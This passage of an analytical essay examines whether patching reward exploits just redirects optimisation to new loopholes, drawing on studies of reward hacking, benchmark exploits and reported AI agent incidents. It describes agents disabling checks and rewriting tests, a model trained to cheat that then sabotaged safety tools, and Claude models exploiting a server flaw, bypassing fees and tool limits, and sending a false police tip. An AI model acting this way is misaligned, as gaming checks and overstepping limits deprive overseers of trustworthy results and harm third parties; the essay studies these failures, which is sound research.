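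| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

New loopholes kept accumulating throughout the runs, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that the problem recurs after each patch. The claim that the next exploit is about as bad has less support. In three of the systems, the best score came in the first dozen or so rounds, and later exploits earned less. In four of the systems, no plan passed in the last round, but this is weak evidence that the loopholes had run out. Each round had only six plans, so the 17 percent for airline tickets is a single plan.

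Liu and colleagues found that the patches often addressed the visible way of earning points without changing the mechanism behind it. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans kept the underlying exploit and adapted to the wording of the patches. This is near redirection, and it happened even though the model could read every rule it was avoiding. Liu and colleagues say it happened often but don't give a count.

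The drug-patent system also offers a real example of the legal pattern that Yudkowsky described without examples. When the maker of a brand-name drug sues a cheaper competitor over a patent, US law can delay the competitor's approval for 30 months. The first patch in the simulation stopped companies from obtaining several such delays, as Congress did in 2003. Later patches restricted paying competitors to stay off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. The simulation then moved on to minor reformulations that prolong a monopoly, which bills still before Congress would limit.

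All these strategies count as near redirection if the mechanism is delaying competition, and as far redirection if it is the particular legal device. The dates alone don't prove that companies changed strategy because of each reform. The model may also have learned this history from its training data, since the reforms and the arguments over them are public. Liu and colleagues call the match in order a tendency, not a guarantee.

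Liu and colleagues multiplied the point losses for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed recall, probably because a plan that stays within the letter of the rules can avoid most of those outcomes.

### A simulator and a judge that are language models

Gemini simulated the outcomes, wrote the patches, matched plans to amendments and decided which plans survived, so its mistakes could reinforce each other. If it treated two plans with the same mechanism as different, it could write a patch that covered only one and later record the other as a new loophole. Some of the near redirection could have come from Gemini writing poor patches, and a skilled legislator might have needed fewer patches.

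Human annotators checked part of this chain. On 100 pairs of plans and amendments, Gemini's verdict matched the final human label 93 times, although the first two annotators agreed on only 83 percent of the pairs. Annotators also accepted 89.8 percent of Gemini's translations of plans into actions. When Gemini had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted its reading 74 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues report no similar check of the patches or the survival verdicts.

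They also tested whether the first model could predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, little better than chance, and mostly picked whichever plan came first. This is some evidence that the plans exploited the rules and not the simulator's preferences, but a search can exploit a scorer without being able to predict it. For example, evolutionary search has produced images that fool classifiers without using any model of the classifier.

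In a sample of 64 plans from SocioHack, 18 described legitimate behaviour that triggered none of the listed actions. The study doesn't track whether such plans became more common as patches accumulated, so it doesn't measure closure.

### Patching a benchmark for graphics code

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to evolve kernels, small programs that carry out neural-network operations on a graphics processor. The search rewarded fast kernels whose output passed a correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used software library. A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the search had used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check.

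*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model with the same benchmark, KernelBench, describes a fault of this kind. The harness ran the reference program first, so the kernel under test could receive the same block of memory with the correct answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass. The researchers changed the harness to run the tested kernel first. This was a broad patch for that fault, because no kernel could find answers that the reference program hadn't yet written.

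Sakana AI also apologised and made its harness more robust. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's statement that the search could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Lange's team at Sakana then ran a new evolutionary search on 200 KernelBench tasks. Its kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch, but the team found that loopholes accounted for much of this speedup. The average fell to 1.49 after they excluded nearly 90 flawed tasks.

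In one excluded task, the last steps apply softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so a list with only one number always gives 1. The winning kernel hard-coded that value and ran 124 times as fast as the original. In another excluded task, the PyTorch version multiplied by a diagonal matrix inefficiently, and a kernel that did it efficiently was 51 times as fast. Both kernels give correct answers, and the second is useful to anyone who needs that operation. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore comes from excluding both exploits and real improvements on badly written code.

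The exploited tasks don't depend on leftover memory, so moving from exploiting leftover memory to exploiting these tasks would be far redirection. But the patch may have had little to do with the change, because Sakana AI already knew about exploits in the tasks when it hardened the first harness, and the later search used a different set of models.

Lange and colleagues then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which checks each kernel with several starting states and input sizes and measures its speed in several ways. Their search found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch for computing a network's output, with smaller gains for the calculations used in training. The stricter benchmark seems to have mostly closed the earlier loopholes, but on two simpler operations the kernels performed worse at input sizes the search had not used. The benchmark checked correctness at several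 sizes, but the search had optimised speed at only one.

This is a milder version of an old exploit, hard-coding a kernel for the one configuration that KernelBench tested. The new kernels still produce correct answers, so the remaining exploit does less harm than earlier ones. Scoring speed over many sizes would remove the incentive for it. Researchers have also begun to alternate exploit and repair as a deliberate method, as in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026).

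### Checks that a candidate can edit, and checks that are too tolerant

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an evolutionary search over coding agents, programs that use a language model to modify software. The agents also modify their own source code (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). The search picks parents from an archive, lets each one rewrite itself, tests the children on programming tasks, and keeps every child that can still edit code.

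In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove a common fault in which an agent claims to have used a tool, such as a test program, and invents the result. They marked genuine tool use in the agent's log so that a separate check could detect invented results, and told the agents not to alter the markers. Agent 114 removed the markers anyway, which disabled the check without fixing the fault. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without tampering.

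The instruction banned removing the markers, but removing them did not lower an agent's score. Selection therefore did not work against agents that removed them, and the ban was effective only if the language model followed it. A broad patch would keep the log outside the code that agents can edit. There seems to be no published rerun with such a patch, so nobody knows which solution would have replaced the exploit.

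The main experiment, on SWE-bench, had a different result. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software faults that uses tests to decide whether a repair works. The best agent gained a routine that rejects its own edits if they are empty or change only test files, and then tries again. Rewriting the tests in its copy of the software did not raise an agent's score, so evolution favoured a safeguard against doing so.

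AlphaEvolve's candidates can exploit approximations in the verifier, the program that scores them, even though they can't edit it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner report using AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems. Tao gives the example of a search for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Computers usually store distances with small rounding errors, so the verifier accepted distances as equal if they matched to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, where the distances differed by too little for the verifier to detect.

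Requiring more decimal places would be a narrow patch, because the search could just move the corners closer together. The mathematicians instead used exact arithmetic, or ranges guaranteed to contain the true value, and scored uncertain cases by the worst possibility. This closes the loophole, provided the verifier also requires the corners to be distinct. A similar loophole appears when a verifier must confirm that a function is never negative but tests it at only a finite number of points. A candidate function can dip below zero between those points, and spacing them more closely only makes the dips narrower.

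In one example, the mathematicians developed a result from AlphaEvolve into a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. They write that this is possible only in rare cases so far, but they expect AlphaEvolve to produce such proofs automatically in future. An approximate solution that only looks right would then fail Lean's check, as long as the formal statement describes the intended problem.

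### Barring exploits from becoming parents

A researcher who can't repair the scoring program can try to keep programs that exploit it from reproducing. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) test this with their system Vesper in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. A coding agent writes, runs and debugs each candidate program. After the harness scores it, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the score, and programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

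They tried Vesper on a standard problem, fitting 26 circles into a 1-by-1 square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result was 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358. The table shows the best valid score from two runs for each setting. All settings had the same limit on how much text the models could read and write. In half the settings, the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts.

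| Model that writes the programs | Database | Best score without detection | Best score with detection | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63110 | 16.6% |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.62721 | 0% |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.63598 | 2.61232 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection improved the results for gpt-5.2-codex. Their figures don't support this, since the best valid score with detection was unchanged in the setup without the database and lower in the setup with it. Detection also used part of the budget. In the setup without the database, gpt-5.2-codex produced 338 programs with detection and 452 without it.

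Exploits were a problem for the ranking. Without detection, gpt-5.2-codex reached raw scores above ten billion. No genuine packing can score above √(26/π), or about 2.88, because the circles' total area can't exceed 1. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 afterwards. A limit of 2.88 in the harness would have been easy to add and would have stopped these exploits, but an exploit that produced a score of 2.8 would still have passed.

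Valid programs may have survived among the exploits because of how Vesper chooses parents. It keeps five separate populations of up to five programs each. It picks parents from the top fifth of a population 70 percent of the time and from the rest 30 percent of the time. Even if an exploit ranked first in every population, valid programs could still produce up to 30 percent of the offspring.

Barring exploits from reproduction also did not stop new ones from appearing. The second agent still flagged an average of 26 programs per run without the database and 92 with it. In a conventional search, removing an exploit's lineage makes the exploit harder to find again. But a language model can write the same exploit from a valid parent, and an agent with access to the database might get the idea from an earlier attempt. With only two runs per setting, however, the higher rate with the database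 could be due to chance.

Each flag is a narrow patch, because it removes one program and leaves the flaw in the scoring program. Ishibashi and colleagues don't classify the exploits by mechanism, so their results can't distinguish near redirection from far redirection. The second agent also used the weaker model throughout and may have missed subtle exploits. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tests more directly whether an improvement is real, by comparing the score available to the agents with results on tasks they never see, across three models and thousands of runs.

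The difference between the two models is relevant to Yudkowsky's prediction that exploits return when search power grows. The weaker model produced no detected exploits, so a researcher who tested only that model could have concluded that the scoring program was sound. The stronger model exploited the same program in every setting with detection. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in the video game NetHack, where an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. Earlier learning methods had exposed no flaw in the task. An agent trained with rewards based on a language model's judgement succeeded 40 percent of the time by eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which made a nearby monster look like the Oracle.

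## How evolutionary search differs from a capable AI agent

Evolutionary search produces controllers as training produces agents, so a developer who changes the training reward and retrains is doing much the same as Krčah did when he changed his jumping score. But a developer can also give a finished agent a new rule. The evolutionary experiments have no counterpart to this, because an evolved controller can't read a rule or look for another way to reach its goal. Yudkowsky's AI does its own searching, so how far the evolutionary results apply to it depends on several differences, some of which strengthen the case for applying them and some of which weaken it.

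### Reach

Mutation makes small changes, so an evolving population usually produces close variants of a forbidden solution first. An agent that plans can switch to an unrelated strategy.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic's report on its Claude models, gives a recent example. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when it ran into an error. It could have stayed close to its first attempt by changing the input and trying again. Instead, it found a security flaw in the university's server and used it to complete the calculations. Because the obstacle was an error and not a ban, the case shows only how far an agent's next attempt can be from its previous one.

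An older and better-known case is weaker evidence. In a safety test, GPT-4 got past a puzzle designed to keep out bots by having a human worker solve it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had supplied the account for hiring workers and suggested hiring one, so the model did not come up with the approach by itself.

Evolution can also make long jumps when its surroundings allow them. Bird and Layzell used real hardware to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They left out capacitors, the components that normally set the wave's frequency. Their fitness function rewarded a stable signal at 25,000 cycles per second, but it also gave some credit for any signal, to help the search get started. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without oscillating stably. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby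 computers. A simulated circuit would have had no computers nearby, so the exploits in most evolutionary experiments may be close together partly because the simulated worlds are small.

An agent that can find distant exploits may still choose a nearby one. In SocioHack, the language model could have proposed almost anything, but many of its later plans adapted the old exploit to the new wording. Evolutionary experiments probably overstate how often the next exploit closely resembles the last one and understate how many different mechanisms a developer has to guard against. The second error matters more in practice, because even a broad patch stops only the exploits that share one mechanism.

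### Growing capability

Most evolutionary experiments keep the size of the search fixed, so they rarely test Yudkowsky's prediction that exploits return as a system's options widen. These experiments therefore probably make patches look more durable than they are.

The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle shows how an exploit can stay hidden until an agent becomes good enough to reach it. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. The environment gave a reward of 50 when the Oracle was next to the agent. Agents trained on this reward alone made no meaningful progress because they almost never came across it.

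The researchers therefore added a second reward. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game and asked which message in each pair was the better sign of progress. They trained a reward model on its answers and gave the agent a weighted sum of the two rewards. The success rate rose to about 30 percent, somewhat below the 40 percent that Dharna and colleagues give.

But the agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they could kill and eat the hallucinogenic mould, and then had to stay near another monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the Oracle. The program that gave the reward checked how the monster appeared to the agent, not what it was.

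This flaw was present from the start. The second reward made the agent better at surviving and fighting, which enabled it to complete a long chain of unlikely steps. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because it came from combining two rewards, neither of which caused the problem alone.

The team also tried a patch under which finding the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. This patch is broad because it covers every source of hallucination in the game. The agents still succeeded, though less often, and Klissarov and colleagues take this as evidence that their method can solve the intended task. The patch probably did close the loophole, but they report the success rate without describing how those agents behaved, and the original successes had also looked genuine until someone watched the agents.

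Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, expect exploitation to get worse as models improve. A score reduces a complicated goal to a few measurements, so very different outputs can earn the same score. A weak checker, for instance, may give a correct proof and an invented argument the same score. Stronger optimisation then finds more of the outputs that the score overrates. They also expect exploits to progress from surface features, such as longer answers, to interference with the tests and tools themselves. If this hypothesis is correct, a model that becomes more capable after an exploit is patched would tend to move to a different mechanism instead of a near variant of that exploit.

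An experiment on two small language models doesn't fit that order. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained models with about three and four billion parameters to solve programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models also had permission to edit the tests, though nobody prompted them to.

Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs:

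1. For about ten training steps, many attempts rewrote the tests. Most failed, because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own code couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any code would pass.

Wu and Tang call this return a "rebound". The first version of the exploit failed without a patch or any other intervention, so the word wrongly suggests that a forbidden exploit came back. By the single-change test, the later version used the same mechanism, because removing permission to edit the tests would have stopped both versions.

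The rebound happened because solving problems legitimately earned so little reward. A model whose code always compiles but solves only one problem in ten averages 0.8 points, compared with 3.5 for a successful rewrite. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each training step, the rebound came sooner. When they switched to easier problems, the larger model kept solving them legitimately and never rebounded, while the smaller model solved fewer and did rebound.

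Greater ability can therefore reduce exploitation if it makes the intended solution easier to reach. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in the video game Minecraft, where a bug let an agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The agent was rewarded for the item but couldn't use it. An agent first trained on a broad collection of human play got stuck collecting these unusable items. Another was first trained on the opening minutes of human games, when players repeatedly craft basic tools. It avoided the bug and crafted real tools, which gave it access to larger rewards later.

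In the happiness example, heroin scores higher than any joke, so no improvement in honest work can match it. In the programming experiment, a correct solution and a successful exploit both earn 3.5 points, so the exploit's only advantage is that it is easier. Fixed-size evolutionary experiments understate the problem most seriously for goals like the one in the happiness example, where a stronger search can always push the score beyond what good behaviour would earn.

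### What a model learns from a patch

A patch affects an evolutionary search only by changing which candidates score badly. If one experimenter forbids a robot from sliding on its belly because she wants it to walk, and another writes the same rule because sliding scratches the paint, the search responds in the same way. A language model may infer the reason for the rule and avoid variants that nobody listed, as Armstrong hoped, but it may also draw a conclusion that nobody intended.

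Anthropic investigated one such unintended lesson in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments that the company had used to develop Claude, and the model learned to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, without being trained to do so. Krčah's toppling pole, by contrast, had no other tasks in which it could misbehave.

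Anthropic's first remedy, standard safety training on chat conversations, acted like a narrow patch. It made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Ofria's organisms similarly stopped replicating only in his test environment, so this pattern does not require any understanding of the test.

Three other measures worked better. Anthropic could prevent the model from learning to cheat, make the safety training more varied, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last measure, a one-line change to the instructions, the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

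The changed instructions left the exploit open but altered what the model learned from using it, presumably because cheating with permission did less to encourage bad behavior elsewhere. A patch that forbids cheating but fails to detect some of it might therefore encourage such behavior, since the model would be rewarded for breaking a rule it had been given. The study didn't test a series of patches, so this is only a possibility.

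Wu and Tang found more encouraging evidence that a patch can cover a general concept. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. Only one sentence in each pair described an illegitimate shortcut. From 60 of these pairs, they calculated a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to taking a shortcut. Activity along this direction was also strong when the model rewrote its programming tests. In one check, the direction ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one 97 percent of the time, while directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality, did little better than chance.

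Wu and Tang then used this shortcut signal to reduce the training reward for attempts that looked like shortcuts. This suppressed cheating more robustly than altering the model's internal activity while it wrote its answers. They penalised only attempts with an above-average signal, because a bonus for a low signal could have encouraged the model to suppress the signal instead of the behaviour. A conventional evolutionary search offers nothing comparable, because a list of joint angles contains no general concept of a shortcut that an experimenter could penalise.

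Evolutionary experiments overstate how many patches a model needs if it generalises well from each one. But a model that generalises badly can carry an exploit into other tasks, and the experiments understate that damage because an evolved exploit stays within its own task.

### Goals

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that a trained agent will search for the highest-scoring flaw in whatever evaluates it. In essays on LessWrong in 2022, he argued that reward shapes an agent's habits and motives during training but need not become what the agent wants. He imagines one child who cares about working hard and another who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother, even if her judgement has the same flaws in both cases.

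An evolutionary algorithm searches for controllers that score well, and the controllers themselves don't search for flaws. Ha and Schmidhuber used such an algorithm to train a small controller inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. Dharna and colleagues report that the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters in the imitation from firing, which would not have worked in the real game. The algorithm kept the controller because it scored well, and the controller had no plan to fool the imitation. Training selects an AI agent's behaviour in a similar way.

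Turner's objection is therefore weaker for patches to a training reward, because a developer who changes the reward and retrains is still running a search that favours whatever scores well. It is stronger for rules that a developer gives to a finished agent, which will look for a way around them only if it has learned to pursue a goal that way.

The NetHack experiment gives Turner some support even for training. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2, keeping nearly the same meaning, and trained new agents with the resulting reward. These agents went down through the dungeon to find the Oracle, although the hallucination exploit was still available and would have earned the same 50 points. The flaw's existence did not determine what the agents learned, and whether they found it seems to have depended on the early habits that the second reward encouraged.

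The reply to Turner is essentially the bet that Yudkowsky offered Christiano on Arbital, that advanced agents will turn out to choose the best of many options by some criterion. An agent that examines enough plans will find some that its own criterion overrates, even if it sincerely cares about the work. Turner answers that an agent that cares about the work has a reason not to search this way, because choosing an overrated plan would undermine what it cares about. This depends on the agent recognising the danger before it chooses a plan, and nobody yet knows how reliably trained agents will do that.

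According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour covered in its October 2026 report as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. In two cases, Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the required fee. Several models got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

These actions don't show that Claude was looking for flaws in an evaluator. Anthropic's assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents found that the models never deviated from trying to solve the assigned exercises, and that they sometimes tried to stop the task. Yudkowsky's precondition is that the system is searching for an outcome that more than one strategy can achieve, and an agent can meet it just by persisting at an ordinary task. Even if Turner is right about evaluators, a blocked agent might still look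 for another route.

The cases don't show how often this happens. Anthropic reported unintended actions but did not compare them with the number of times Claude met a restriction and stopped. Some cases also look like mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had instructions to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. If those environments contributed to the behaviour, part of the cause was selection by a flawed score, as in evolutionary search, and correcting the score should help. But a model can carry habits learned from one score over to tasks that use another, which an evolved controller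 has little opportunity to do.

### Reversibility

Someone running an evolutionary search who gets a patch wrong can delete the population and start again. The first patch often failed in the case reports, so most of their optimism depends on being able to try again.

Developers of current AI systems can also retrain a model, but they can't always undo what it has already done, whereas an exploit in a simulator does no harm before someone notices it. During one task in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police say that their system marked the tip as spam and that it never reached their Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it.

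Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. This is a broad patch for those evaluations, because all the actions on outside websites depended on live access. The company also built automatic blocking tools, and The Tribune reports that the tools stopped every case the company had found. That test is necessary, but it covers only known exploits. The retrained CLIP model passed a similar test and still failed against new images.

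Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task stops the agent from looking for its next-best option, which it could still do under an ordinary ban. The safeguard helps only if the classifier flags the attempt, but a person can then examine what happened before the agent tries anything else.

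Yudkowsky's worst case begins when people can no longer edit the AI against its will. According to Arbital, this might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, did not deceive them and let them change its goals, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Experimenters using evolutionary search never have to rely on the program's cooperation, because they control it and can stop it whenever they like. All their results come from conditions in which a failed patch means little more than running the search again, so the results understate the harm a failure could do when no further correction is possible.
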